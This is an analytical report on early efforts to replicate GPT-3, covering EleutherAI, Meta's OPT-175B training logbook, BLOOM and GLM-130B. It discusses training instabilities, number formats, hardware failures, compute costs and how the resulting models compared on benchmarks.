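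Some of what the members said and did supports this. Safety research was one of their main reasons for building models, and Black and colleagues discuss at length whether releasing theirs would accelerate progress. In March 2022 Leahy launched Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, partly because he wanted an organisation that could keep dangerous findings private. But the group had publicly announced a GPT-3-scale model in January 2021, and in July 2021 its members wrote that they had code that could scale to 175 billion parameters and "just needed the hardware". Neither retrospective gives reluctance as a reason for stopping.

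The size of the cluster also casts doubt on the claim that the group could have gone further. At the speed the members achieved, 96 chips would have needed about 325 days to repeat GPT-3's computation, even without crashes. To finish much sooner, the group would have needed CoreWeave to lend several times as many chips, and it had already waited most of a year for those 96. A lack of chips is therefore the best-supported explanation for the choice of 20 billion parameters in late 2021, though reluctance may have made members less willing to wait for more chips.

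The failure to build a larger model afterwards has other explanations. Several leaders left in 2022, and it was hard to keep volunteers on tedious work. By the end of that year, other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, so the original purpose was less urgent. After becoming a non-profit institute in early 2023, EleutherAI broadened its focus from training and releasing models to studying them. Unwillingness to speed up the field could have mattered more at this stage, when CoreWeave's hardware was no longer so new and scarce.

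Whatever kept the group from training a larger model, the finished one shows that volunteers could learn to train at 20 billion parameters within about a year and a half, including a long wait for hardware. If the members had lacked the skill to go further, tacit know-how would look like a serious barrier, since more than a year of practice, free software and expert advice would not have been enough to overcome it. But they never tried and failed to train a model with 175 billion parameters. If they lacked chips, the case supports Cottier's view that compute was the main obstacle, but shows only that hardware ran short before the members reached the limit of their skill. If they chose to stop, their decision doesn't show whether they could have trained a larger model.

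Cottier is 65% confident that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough compute. He bases this on the view of Sid Black, the lead developer, that the group was held back more by a lack of compute than by a lack of talent. But he adds that people easily underestimate such a task before they have done it. Members of the group, for example, believed their code was ready for 175 billion parameters, but it ran poorly on the new cluster until they had spent two weeks on it. Training a model nearly nine times as large as the one they built, on many more chips, would probably have caused further unexpected problems.

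## OPT-175B: Meta's attempt to copy GPT-3 and its public logbook

When Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, it also published a 114-page logbook that its engineers had kept during training. They had recorded failures, guesses and changes of plan as they happened, details that papers usually leave out. In Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Susan Zhang and two colleagues wrote that the notes would help other researchers build on the work and would disclose the "human overhead" of a run that becomes unstable.

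Meta's researchers had already released models of GPT-3's type with up to 13 billion parameters. Zhang had also worked at OpenAI, though on reinforcement learning systems, according to Fu (2023), who announced one of her talks in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*. The logbook therefore shows what experienced engineers with plenty of chips and OpenAI's paper still found difficult at 175 billion parameters.

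### The false starts

In autumn 2021 Meta gave a team of five engineers 1,024 A100 chips for three months. (Cottier's count of 11 people evidently covers more than training.) The team expected training to take about 33 days without interruption, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on a workshop where Zhang spoke. That left about two months to design the model and choose its settings.

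The engineers first tested their code and data on smaller models. When they trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, caused sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates, so they dropped those parts. They also removed the many duplicate documents they found in the Pile and advised later users to do the same.

About ten false starts followed in the first month. The team began with settings from other work in its own lab. When those went badly, it reduced the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), moved towards the settings OpenAI had reported for GPT-3, and adjusted a limit on the size of each correction. Often a change didn't help, and the engineers went back to an earlier configuration. Then they found a bug in the code that divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. According to *Infrastructure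 and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, this meant that some of the earlier trials had been wasted, since the bug, rather than the settings, could have caused their bad results.

Run 11, the first attempt at the full training run, used the team's best guesses but was also unstable. Around this time the engineers tightened the limit on corrections, tried a published formula that was supposed to improve stability, replaced one of the model's mathematical functions with a simpler one, and changed how the model represents each token's position. After watching the loss, they gave up on run 11 and started run 12, which eventually became OPT-175B.

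By then the team had decided to follow other groups' published settings as closely as possible, because it had no time for a systematic search and results from small models were an unreliable guide to large ones. A talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, also covered the difficulty of generalizing from small models. Zhang and colleagues copied most of GPT-3's design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They set the parameters' random starting values as in Nvidia's Megatron-LM code, which includes an example script for a model of GPT-3's size.

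So after a month of experiments, the team ended up with settings that had mostly been public before it started. OpenAI had published its settings without saying which mattered or how far one could safely depart from them. Someone who had trained such a model could have told the team in a short email to start there. That advice might not have been enough, though. Zhang told the workshop that the best settings seemed to differ between the A100 and the V100, the chip OpenAI had used.

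### Broken machines

The final run used 992 of the 1,024 chips. The other 32 were probably spares, because the team had learned to keep a few in reserve to replace broken ones. Each chip performed up to 147 trillion operations a second, about 17% more than Nvidia's researchers had reported on similar hardware. The engineers therefore had no trouble splitting a very large model efficiently across the chips, but keeping the run going was harder.

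Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 machines in all, nearly as many as the 124 eight-chip machines the run needed at a time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times, based on the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts. Manual and automatic restarts combined, hardware failures interrupted training about once every 13 or 14 hours.

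Many logbook entries are about this work, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" (a node is one machine) and "We need to swap out 68." The engineers spent much of each day watching graphs of the loss and the state of the cluster. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so the engineers had little time to think before the next restart.

### FP16 and the loss scale

Much of the instability involved how the chips stored numbers. The team kept OPT-175B's parameters in FP16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which determines the range, and ten for the digits. FP16 takes half as much memory as the standard 32-bit format, FP32, and the A100 calculates much faster with it. But the largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, and it rounds anything smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero.

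This causes trouble with the gradient, the list of numbers the program uses to correct each parameter. Many entries are so small that FP16 turns them into zeros, and the model then learns nothing from them. The usual solution is loss scaling, in which the program multiplies the loss by a factor called the loss scale before computing the gradient. This makes every entry in the gradient larger by the same factor. The program then divides the entries by that factor in FP32 before changing the parameters. For example, an entry of 10⁻⁸ would become zero in FP16. With a loss scale of 1,024 it becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold, and the division restores its true value.

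If the loss scale is too high, the largest entries exceed 65,504 and overflow. Meta used dynamic loss scaling, in which the program adjusts the loss scale during training. In a typical version, the program skips the current correction after an overflow and halves the loss scale. If a set number of steps then pass without an overflow, it doubles the loss scale. In a healthy run, the loss scale goes up and down without getting very small.

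In a diverging run, numbers inside the model grow so large that halving the loss scale no longer prevents overflow. The program keeps skipping corrections and halving the loss scale. Ten overflows in a row take it from 1,024 to 1, and ten more take it below 0.001. A loss scale below 1 shrinks the gradient instead of enlarging it, so more of the small entries round to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss scale as "crashing to 0". The crash is mainly a symptom of the oversized numbers, but it also stops the model from learning.

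The team noticed that these crashes tended to coincide with divergences and with sudden growth in the activations of the model's last layer. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes text. The engineers tracked the overall size of these activations using their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

The engineers used both signals to choose where to restart, looking for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still "healthy" (1.0 or higher) and after which the norm would fall instead of growing without limit. Anyone can read the loss scale off a graph, but the later course of the norm also depends on what the engineers change when they restart, so they had to choose a checkpoint, try it and watch. They risked another divergence if they didn't go back far enough, but going back further than necessary wasted good training.

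The team could have used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range that the A100 also supports. Zhang called this an oversight.

### Changes during the run

The engineers usually responded to a divergence with the standard remedy, a lower learning rate from an earlier checkpoint, but they also made other changes while the run was under way:

| Change | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
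| Lower learning rate, from an earlier checkpoint | Makes every correction smaller | The run recovered and continued |
| Gradient clipping cut from 1.0 to 0.3 | Limits the largest corrections more tightly | Training became more stable early in the run |
| Loss scale reset | Restores the factor after a crash | The run recovered from some divergences but not others |
| AdamW replaced by SGD | Uses a simpler rule for correcting the parameters | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |
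| Newer version of Megatron | Replaces part of the training code | The activation norm came under less pressure, and training ran faster |

Gradient clipping limits the norm of the whole gradient. If the norm is 2, a limit of 1.0 halves every entry, and a limit of 0.3 reduces every entry to 15% of its original size. Gradients with norms below the limit are unchanged, so clipping mainly protects the model from an occasional very bad batch of text.

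AdamW and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are rules for using gradients to correct a model's parameters. AdamW adjusts each parameter's step using a running record of its recent gradients, while SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues present the switch to SGD as one of several experiments in handling divergences, and Teague calls it a "side quest".

These results don't show which changes were necessary. When the run recovered after the team lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint, either step alone might have been enough. Repeating the same stretch of training with only one of the changes would have settled this, but it would have occupied the whole cluster. In the abstract that Fu circulated, Zhang warned that the experiments would look "rather haphazard" because the team lacked the computing time to test every choice. Teague reports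 that the engineers had no formal procedure for experiments and settled most decisions by debate.

Meta's choice of learning rate may have made the run less stable. OPT-175B's peak rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice what OpenAI had published for GPT-3, although the team was otherwise following OpenAI closely. OPT-175B also processed fewer tokens per step, about 2 million against GPT-3's 3.2 million, which makes each gradient noisier. Lowering the learning rate was the team's most reliable fix for divergences, so starting lower might have avoided some of them. But the high rate can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang told the workshop that Meta's 66-billion-parameter version, which had a lower peak rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, was even more unstable.

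### Where the time went

At the speed Meta reported, its chips should have needed only 25 days for the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 took:

3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.16 million seconds ≈ 25 days

The team's own estimate was 33 days. Most of the difference seems to come from calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, as they probably did for GPT-NeoX-20B. A training program can throw away activations and recompute them when it needs them for the gradient, which raises the cost from about six operations per parameter and token to about eight:

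8 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta's total was 4.30 × 10²³ operations, which also fits once one adds the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another. At 147 trillion operations a second per chip, that takes 34 days on 992 chips, or 33 days on all 1,024. This match means that OPT-175B's hardware utilisation of 47% includes the repeated work. Without that work, utilisation was about 35%, well above the 21% reported for GPT-3.

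The same total shows that the model trained on about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. A reader's summary, *lessons from opt logbook*, gives the amount as about 180 billion, which is the size of Meta's dataset. But training on 180 billion tokens would have needed only about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, even with the repeated work, and the summary itself puts the computation at about 4 × 10²³, which corresponds to 300 billion tokens. The team had also planned its learning-rate schedule for 300 billion. On average, then, the model went through the dataset about 1.7 times.

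Training took nearly twice as long as the planned 33 days. It ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, although Zhang has also given the length as 56 days. (The extra week may be the abandoned run 11, but this is a guess.) The cluster therefore spent only a little over half its time (52% of 63 days, or 59% of 56) on training that ended up in the finished model. Cottier's figure of 33 days for the training run counts only the time needed for computation and leaves out the interruptions. The whole project took about three months, most of it spent on the final run.

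Hardware and human judgement both contributed to the lost time. When a machine broke, the team lost the time needed to find and replace it, plus the training done since the last checkpoint. When training diverged, they lost the training between their chosen restart point and the crash, and more if the next attempt also failed. The stalled experiment with SGD also used up time on working machines. Some of the apparent loss may have come from slower training rather than interruptions. The chips reached "up to" 147 trillion operations a second, and training sped up when the team installed the newer Megatron, so the chips must have been slower for part of the run.

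Citing the logbook, Bauer, Bode and colleagues say in a presentation on failures in large computers that 18 of 54 days were lost to errors. If broken machines had caused all of that loss, each of the roughly 105 hardware restarts would account for about four hours on average. This is believable for a failure that had to wait for an engineer, but seems long for an automatic restart. Hardware therefore probably caused much of the lost time, though not all of it. We can't work out a more exact split from the number of restarts, because some took far longer than others.

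At $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, the 22 to 29 days beyond the 34 needed for the computation itself cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million. Three months at that rate cost about $5.5 million, close to Cottier's estimate of $6 million for all the project's compute.

### Rules, judgement and luck

A written rule or a routine test could have prevented several of the problems, most clearly the bug in the code that split the layers. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends quick automated tests, including comparisons between two calculations that should give the same result. Comparing a small model's results with and without the split would probably have caught the bug before it spoiled any large trials. Advice to keep spare machines ready, remove duplicates from the Pile, begin with OpenAI's settings and use bfloat16 would fit on one page. The team lacked some of this knowledge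 at the start, but none of it takes long practice to learn.

Which machine broke on a given night was bad luck, but a cluster of this size will have failures regularly, and a team can prepare for them with frequent checkpoints and automatic restarts. More experience might have made the 35 manual restarts faster or fewer. But Zhang said the team had no access to parts of the hardware and software it depended on, so even a very skilled engineer could not have investigated every fault.

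The engineers relied most on judgement when training became unstable. They had to decide when run 11 was beyond saving, which checkpoint to return to, how far to lower the learning rate and when to stop trying SGD. Many of these problems were hard to reproduce on smaller models. These decisions are the strongest evidence of tacit know-how in the project. EleutherAI's members reported no divergence with GPT-NeoX-20B, so their year of practice may not have prepared them to make such decisions.

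The team did turn some of what it learned into instructions. The paper gives its advice on choosing a checkpoint in one sentence, and the logbook gives examples. *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, recommends them as some of the best sources on handling instabilities, and Meta AI hoped its own would help newcomers to the field. Readers can learn from Meta's logbook what to watch and what to try first, but it is less useful for learning when to leave a run alone, because the engineers rarely found out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

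Inexperience caused Meta only a modest delay. The month of false starts and the time lost during the final run add up to less than two months of the 23-month lag, and broken machines caused part of that lost time. Meta could absorb the delay because it had the cluster for three months. A group that had borrowed the same chips for only the 33 days the computation required would have used up its time on false starts.

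## BLOOM and GLM-130B: two public research projects

While Meta's engineers were training OPT-175B in private, an international research project called BigScience was keeping public notes on similar problems as it prepared to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The engineer Stas Bekman, who wrote Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, noted that people often discuss companies' refusal to release their models but pay little attention to the "hidden knowledge" of how to train them. BigScience tried to write that knowledge down as it learned it. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trained its model GLM-130B in the same months of 2022, also published a long list of its failures.

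### Who built BLOOM

By its own count, BigScience (2022) brought together more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries for a year. Far fewer people trained the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf had conceived the project. GENCI, the French state's supercomputing agency, donated about a million chip-hours on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

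The final run used 384 A100 chips, with 32 more as spares. It began on 11 March 2022, as BigScience (2022) announced, and took about three and a half months. The model trained on 350 billion tokens in 59 languages, including programming languages. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 used.

The engineers had expert help from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had already trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM developers answered numerous questions. Bekman thanks both teams for "experiential advice" and calls the people who shared their expertise the most important part of the technology. As with EleutherAI, this help makes BLOOM weaker evidence of what outsiders can do with papers and code alone.

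### The trial runs that kept diverging

Before BLOOM, BigScience trained a model with 104 billion parameters, whose stated purpose was "to learn how to deal with training instabilities". The engineers made the model extra wide for this reason. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the layers. The trial model's width was 11,600, close to GPT-3's 12,288, although it had about 40% fewer parameters.

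BigScience's 104B-parameter trials were practice at nearly full size, which few groups could afford. Entries in *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) date from late September, and BigScience was still adding data at the end of November. Bekman describes the result as "a complete failure". Sometimes the loss jumped and took 2,000 steps to come back down, which would have taken two and a half days at the speed of the later BLOOM run. More often it never recovered, and in some trials it drifted upwards without any jump.

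The engineers started with a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, the value OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Halving it helped until about step 11,500, when a huge spike set the run back by some 2,000 steps. They paused that trial and turned to other ideas.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some text, 400 steps' worth in one example, sometimes rescued a run. Changing the random seed, which reshuffles the text, usually moved the spike to another point in the run. This suggests that particular passages could trigger a spike in an already fragile model but were not the underlying cause.

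Another remedy was to start with smaller random parameters, which greatly improved stability. To compute one number in a layer, the model multiplies each of the n numbers for a token by a parameter and adds up the products. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the parameters a typical size of s, the sum has a typical size of s × √n. A wider model therefore needs a smaller s to keep its numbers in the same range. The engineers took a formula from an earlier paper:

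s = √(2 ÷ (5 × n)) = √(2 ÷ (5 × 11,600)) ≈ 0.0059

They rounded this to 0.006. For their 530-billion-parameter model, Nvidia and Microsoft had used a slightly smaller value, √(1 ÷ (3 × n)). With BLOOM's width of 14,336, that formula gives:

s = √(1 ÷ (14,336 × 3)) = √(1 ÷ 43,008) ≈ 0.0048

BigScience's formula makes the typical sum about 0.63 at any width, and Nvidia and Microsoft's makes it about 0.58. Researchers can share this kind of know-how in one line, even though it takes months to find.

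The engineers also tried a longer warm-up of the learning rate, a different width-to-depth ratio, a shorter memory for past gradients and a more careful way of multiplying numbers inside the model. They did not report that any of these solved the problem.

### From FP16 to bfloat16

The trials ran in FP16, the number format that also caused problems for Meta. Bekman concluded that training a huge model in FP16 is "a no-no". The alternative, bfloat16, uses eight of its 16 bits for the exponent and seven for the digits, while FP16 uses five and ten. The 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits, so bfloat16 can match its range and hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

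In FP16, 250 × 250 = 62,500 fits, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 is too large. (Bekman gives 255 × 255 as an example of an overflow, but 65,025 just fits.) Suppose a bad batch of text makes some numbers inside the model a thousand times larger for a few steps. In FP16 they overflow and the loss scale crashes, as it did for Meta. In bfloat16 the same numbers stay within range, so the program can compute a correction, and the following steps may bring them back down.

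The drawback of bfloat16 is its low precision. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only the even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 256, it rounds the result back to 256, no matter how many times it repeats the addition. Training involves many additions of this kind, because the program processes each batch in small portions and sums their gradients. Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer at Microsoft, therefore wrote software that did the sums in 32 bits and left the rest of the calculation in bfloat16. He began in January 2022, once the team knew it would have A100s.

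The team could not have switched to bfloat16 much earlier, because Jean Zay's older V100 chips do not support it and the A100s arrived only shortly before the final run. Much of the struggle with the 104-billion-parameter model was therefore due to hardware. Bekman reports that the Nvidia and Microsoft teams gave the same advice about FP16 after training their own large model. Even if BigScience had received that advice before its trials began, its engineers would not have had the chips to follow it.

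### A remedy that nobody retested

The engineers also kept a change they had discovered during the FP16 trials. A language model begins with an embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. BigScience followed the embedding with a normalisation step, which rescales each list to a standard average and spread so that no token enters the model with unusually large numbers. The engineers got the idea from bitsandbytes, a software library they were experimenting with, which includes an embedding with this step built in. The step made the 104-billion-parameter model much more stable.

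The normalisation step has its own parameters, so engineers can't add it halfway through a training run. BigScience had to decide whether to include it before BLOOM's training started.

The extra step also lowers a model's scores. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, compared models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without the step, each trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. On 27 tasks given without worked examples, the average score was 43.46 without the step and 42.24 with it. Random guessing would score 33.3, so the step removed about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing. The drop was nearly twice the 0.67 points that the plain model gained from training on 300 billion tokens instead of 112 billion. Le Scao and colleagues still thought the step might be worthwhile in models above 100 billion parameters,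 because those are so unstable.

BLOOM kept the extra step, though it may no longer have needed it. The engineers had found the step useful in FP16, but BLOOM trained in bfloat16, which removed at least one major cause of the instability. To check whether the step was still needed, the team would have had to start a run of similar size without it and see whether training diverged, using borrowed chips that were available for a limited time. Keeping the step was a sensible precaution. How much it reduced BLOOM's performance is also uncertain, since a reduction measured on one pair of small models may not carry over to a model more than a hundred times as large.

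A later group that copied BLOOM's design would also have copied this step. Published recipes can include steps that even the original builders don't know the value of.

### A difficult launch and a smooth run

Bekman found the two months before training started the hardest. Ruwase's software was new and had bugs, and several faults appeared only when the team first used all 48 eight-chip machines together. For example, the program froze until the engineers divided the parameters into smaller groups and changed how the program sent work to the chips.

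After that, the run went surprisingly smoothly. One or two chips failed each week. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure erased an hour and a half of training on average. A software bug and full disks caused several stoppages of five to ten hours each. Usually one person watched the run, and because team members lived in both Europe and western Canada, nobody had to be on call at night.

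BLOOM's engineers also had better luck with their hardware than Meta's engineers did. At OPT-175B's rate of hardware restarts, a 400-chip cluster would have had nearly five failures a week.

### GLM-130B's thirty failed trials

The Tsinghua project began at a brainstorming meeting in December 2021. In *GLM-130B*, the university's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) says it wanted an accurate model for both Chinese and English that anyone could download. The group had already built WuDao, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that uses only some of them for each token, and smaller models that use all of them. But after its first attempt in January 2022, it realised that it had "significantly underestimated" the difficulty. A model with more than 100 billion parameters behaved quite differently from one with 10 billion.

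At first they had only a few donated chips for tests, and no organisation would sponsor a model that the team planned to give away. By March they were testing their code on several makes of chip, including Huawei's Ascend and the processors of China's Sunway supercomputer. On 26 April the start-up Zhipu AI, where several of the team had interned, offered 96 machines with eight A100s each. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July and covered 400 billion tokens. It took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3.

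Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, report more than 30 failed trials at this scale before the final run. Their month-by-month history shows that many of the problems were ordinary bugs:

- In March the program could not resume properly from a checkpoint, because the code that supplied the text had not saved its place in the random order.
- In April, after a trial had failed to settle for a week, the team found that different parts of the model were using different random orders. The program had been comparing the model's predictions with the answers for other passages.
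- More than 20,000 steps into the final run, the team noticed that it had included the wrong set of practice tasks, and corrected the data without restarting.

The April bug's symptom, a model that won't learn, is also a symptom of a bad learning rate or a badly designed network. Meta's engineers had wasted trials in the same way. An experienced engineer might suspect the data sooner, but someone with no experience could catch the bug with a simple check that inputs match answers.

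### What stopped the spikes in GLM-130B

Tsinghua's team knew about bfloat16 but chose FP16, accepting a harder training run so that people could run the finished model on cheap machines. In its tests, bfloat16 needed about 15% more memory, and chips such as the V100 could not use it. The team also chose the model's size with cheap machines in mind. In FP16, 130 billion parameters fill 260 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with eight 40-gigabyte A100s, while GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would not.

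They therefore had to control the size of the numbers by other means. Most models of GPT-3's type normalise the numbers before each layer's calculation. In GLM-130B this crashed early, while normalising afterwards, or both before and after, failed later. The team finally adopted DeepNorm, which Microsoft researchers had published in March 2022:

output = normalise(α × input + layer(input)), with α = √(2 × number of layers)

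GLM-130B has 70 layers, so α = √140 ≈ 11.8. Each layer's input is weighted almost twelve times as heavily as in an ordinary model, so no single layer can change the result very much. DeepNorm also gives some of each layer's parameters correspondingly smaller initial values.

The embedding was another source of trouble. Zeng and colleagues noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the size of the gradient, and that the spike usually came from the embedding. Early in training, its gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. Their remedy was to use only a tenth of it. In the program they replaced each embedding w with:

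0.1 × w + 0.9 × (a copy of w that the program treats as fixed)

The two terms add up to w, so the model's predictions stay the same. But only the first term contributes to the gradient, which falls to 10% of its former size. The change removed most of the spikes. The final run had only three divergences, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped with those.

It is less clear why shrinking the embedding gradient works. GLM-130B used AdamW, which adapts each parameter's step to its recent gradients, so a constant reduction should largely cancel out. Gradient clipping may be part of the explanation. Clipping scales down the whole gradient at once, so without the reduction, a spike in the embedding gradient would also have shrunk the gradients for every other layer.

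Zeng and colleagues give most of the credit to DeepNorm and the smaller embedding gradient. But in their own history, training still failed after they switched to DeepNorm, and the entry marked "Success" is for a different change. Attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others, gives every pair of tokens a score and converts the scores into shares. In large models the scores could exceed FP16's limit, so the team did the conversion in 32 bits. The changes probably worked together, and the team could not afford to repeat the full run with each one removed.

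Better number formats would not have prevented every failure. Zeng and colleagues list Google's PaLM as a model that was trained in bfloat16 and still needed manual adjustment. The developers of Marin, an open model with 32 billion parameters, later found, as the Tsinghua team had, that unusually large gradients often came just before a loss spike. They report that they eventually fixed the problem by adding another normalisation step, applied to the numbers used to compute the attention scores.

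GLM-130B matched GPT-3 on the tests its team chose. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2% to GPT-3's 76.2%. Part of its lead on the second test comes from its design, which lets it read the given text in both directions. When it was restricted to one direction, as GPT-3 is, the two models scored about the same.

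### What the two teams found separately

| Problem | BLOOM | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers too large for FP16 | Changed to bfloat16 | Kept FP16, but used 32 bits for attention shares |
| Unstable embedding | Extra normalisation step | Embedding gradient cut to a tenth |
| Embedding takes memory on the first and last chips | 70 layers, with the embedding counted as two more | 72 layers planned, two removed |
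| Some layer shapes run slowly on the chips | Rejected a better design because an awkward width slowed it down | Chose text lengths that suited the A100 |
| Telling the model the order of tokens | ALiBi | Rotary encoding |

Both teams ended up with 70 layers for the same practical reason. They also saw that the shape of a calculation can affect its speed as much as its size does. Le Scao and colleagues found that SwiGLU, a newer design for part of each layer, was slightly more accurate but ran slowly, so BLOOM did not use it. They later traced the slowness to a width of 5,456, which does not divide evenly among the chip's processing units, and then recommended SwiGLU to others.

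The teams reached opposite conclusions about how to represent the order of tokens. Le Scao's group tested 1.3-billion-parameter models and found ALiBi clearly better than rotary encoding (43.70 against 41.46 on the 27 tasks). Tsinghua tested 110-million-parameter models and found rotary encoding better at predicting text. Both may be right, because the models differed in size, design and data, and the teams measured different things. A newcomer who read both papers would still not know which method to use.

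Tsinghua's engineers also tried BLOOM's remedy for the embedding, an extra normalisation step. In April 2022 they judged it "almost equivalent" to gradient shrinking for stability. They preferred shrinking, citing BigScience's finding that the normalisation step harms performance. Members of the team had already used gradient shrinking in CogView, an earlier image-generation model, but two of CogView's other techniques failed at GLM-130B's larger size.

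The two projects shared a good deal of public material. Both used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and Tsinghua trained on EleutherAI's Pile and on task instructions that BigScience had collected. Meta's logbook appeared two months after BLOOM's run began and the same week that GLM-130B's did, too late to help either team plan. Bekman could cite it only as confirmation. BigScience's notes were available earlier, but when Tsinghua's team surveyed existing large models in December 2021, it found little public information about how developers had trained them and what had gone wrong. Three groups therefore struggled with FP16 largely independently, within about nine months of one another.

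### Lost time and missing skill

The final runs can be compared by dividing the arithmetic each model needed, without repeated calculations, by the most that its chips could have done between the first day and the last:

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | 992 | 384 | 768 |
| Length of run | 63 days | About 106 days | 58 days |
| Arithmetic needed | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
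| Share of the chips' maximum | 19% | 34% | 26% |

BLOOM's run was the most efficient, as one would expect if the engineers had learned from the failed trials. But they also had fewer chips to coordinate and fewer breakdowns. The table leaves out the trials, where BigScience and Tsinghua had most of their failures.

Both models were ready about 26 months after GPT-3 became public. BigScience's engineers worked on theirs for about 14 months, and Tsinghua's project took seven months from the first meeting to the finished model. Both teams did some of their learning while waiting for chips, so adding the learning time to the waiting time would overstate the delay. If BigScience had had A100s in September 2021, it could have moved to bfloat16 that autumn and probably avoided much of its trouble. But if Zhipu AI had lent Tsinghua the same 768 chips for 60 days in January 2022, the team would probably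 have spent most of that time on failed runs, because it had not yet found its bugs and Microsoft had not yet published DeepNorm.

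## Why the open copies fell short of GPT-3, and how LLaMA caught up

A group can complete a training run of GPT-3's size and still end up with a worse model. OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B each took about as much compute as GPT-3, but whether they matched it depends partly on which OpenAI model "GPT-3" refers to. They should be compared with the original 2020 model, which OpenAI offered as davinci and which had only been pretrained. By 2022 OpenAI was also selling text-davinci-002, a successor with instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), and people often called that GPT-3 too.

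### Meta's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, using the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, and compared its results mainly with OpenAI's published scores. Without worked examples in the prompts, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both model families' scores rose and fell unpredictably with model size, probably because the tests had so few questions (one had only 56). With worked examples, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the paper's text that OPT performed "similarly" to GPT-3 on average, but in the graph's caption they wrote that it "lags behind".

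OPT's poor result on MultiRC, a reading test, may not reflect a weakness in the model. When Meta's team ran GPT-3 on the same test through OpenAI's online service, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score, probably because the two companies ran the test differently.

Cottier at first counted OPT as a successful replication. When a reader questioned this, he replied that he probably would not count it as one if he were starting again. He had held the report back for some months and missed newer evidence in that time.

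### Stanford's tests

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University ran 30 models through the same English-language tests, normally with the same five worked examples in each prompt. They found that the best closed models were consistently more accurate than the open ones, though OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B had greatly narrowed the gap within a year.

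However, the closed models at the top were text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The original GPT-3 was not among them. On several tests it was far behind its own successor, as the copies were:

| HELM test | text-davinci-002 | Original GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles in plain language | 65.1% | 29.4% (OPT) or less |
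| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 35.0% | 16% or less |
| Questions that invite common errors (TruthfulQA) | 62.0% | 36.2% or less |

On the reasoning puzzles, OPT came second among the models trained mainly on ordinary text, so it did at least as well as the original GPT-3. Liang and colleagues describe OPT as one of the most accurate models overall. OPT and BLOOM were better than the original GPT-3 at predicting text from three collections, but one of these was the Pile, and Meta had trained OPT on part of it.

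The format of a test can affect scores more than the differences between models do, as EleutherAI's members had also found. On HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, OPT scored 79.1% when the testers had it rate each answer separately, about the same as GPT-3's published 78.9%. When they listed all the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam, OPT scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing.

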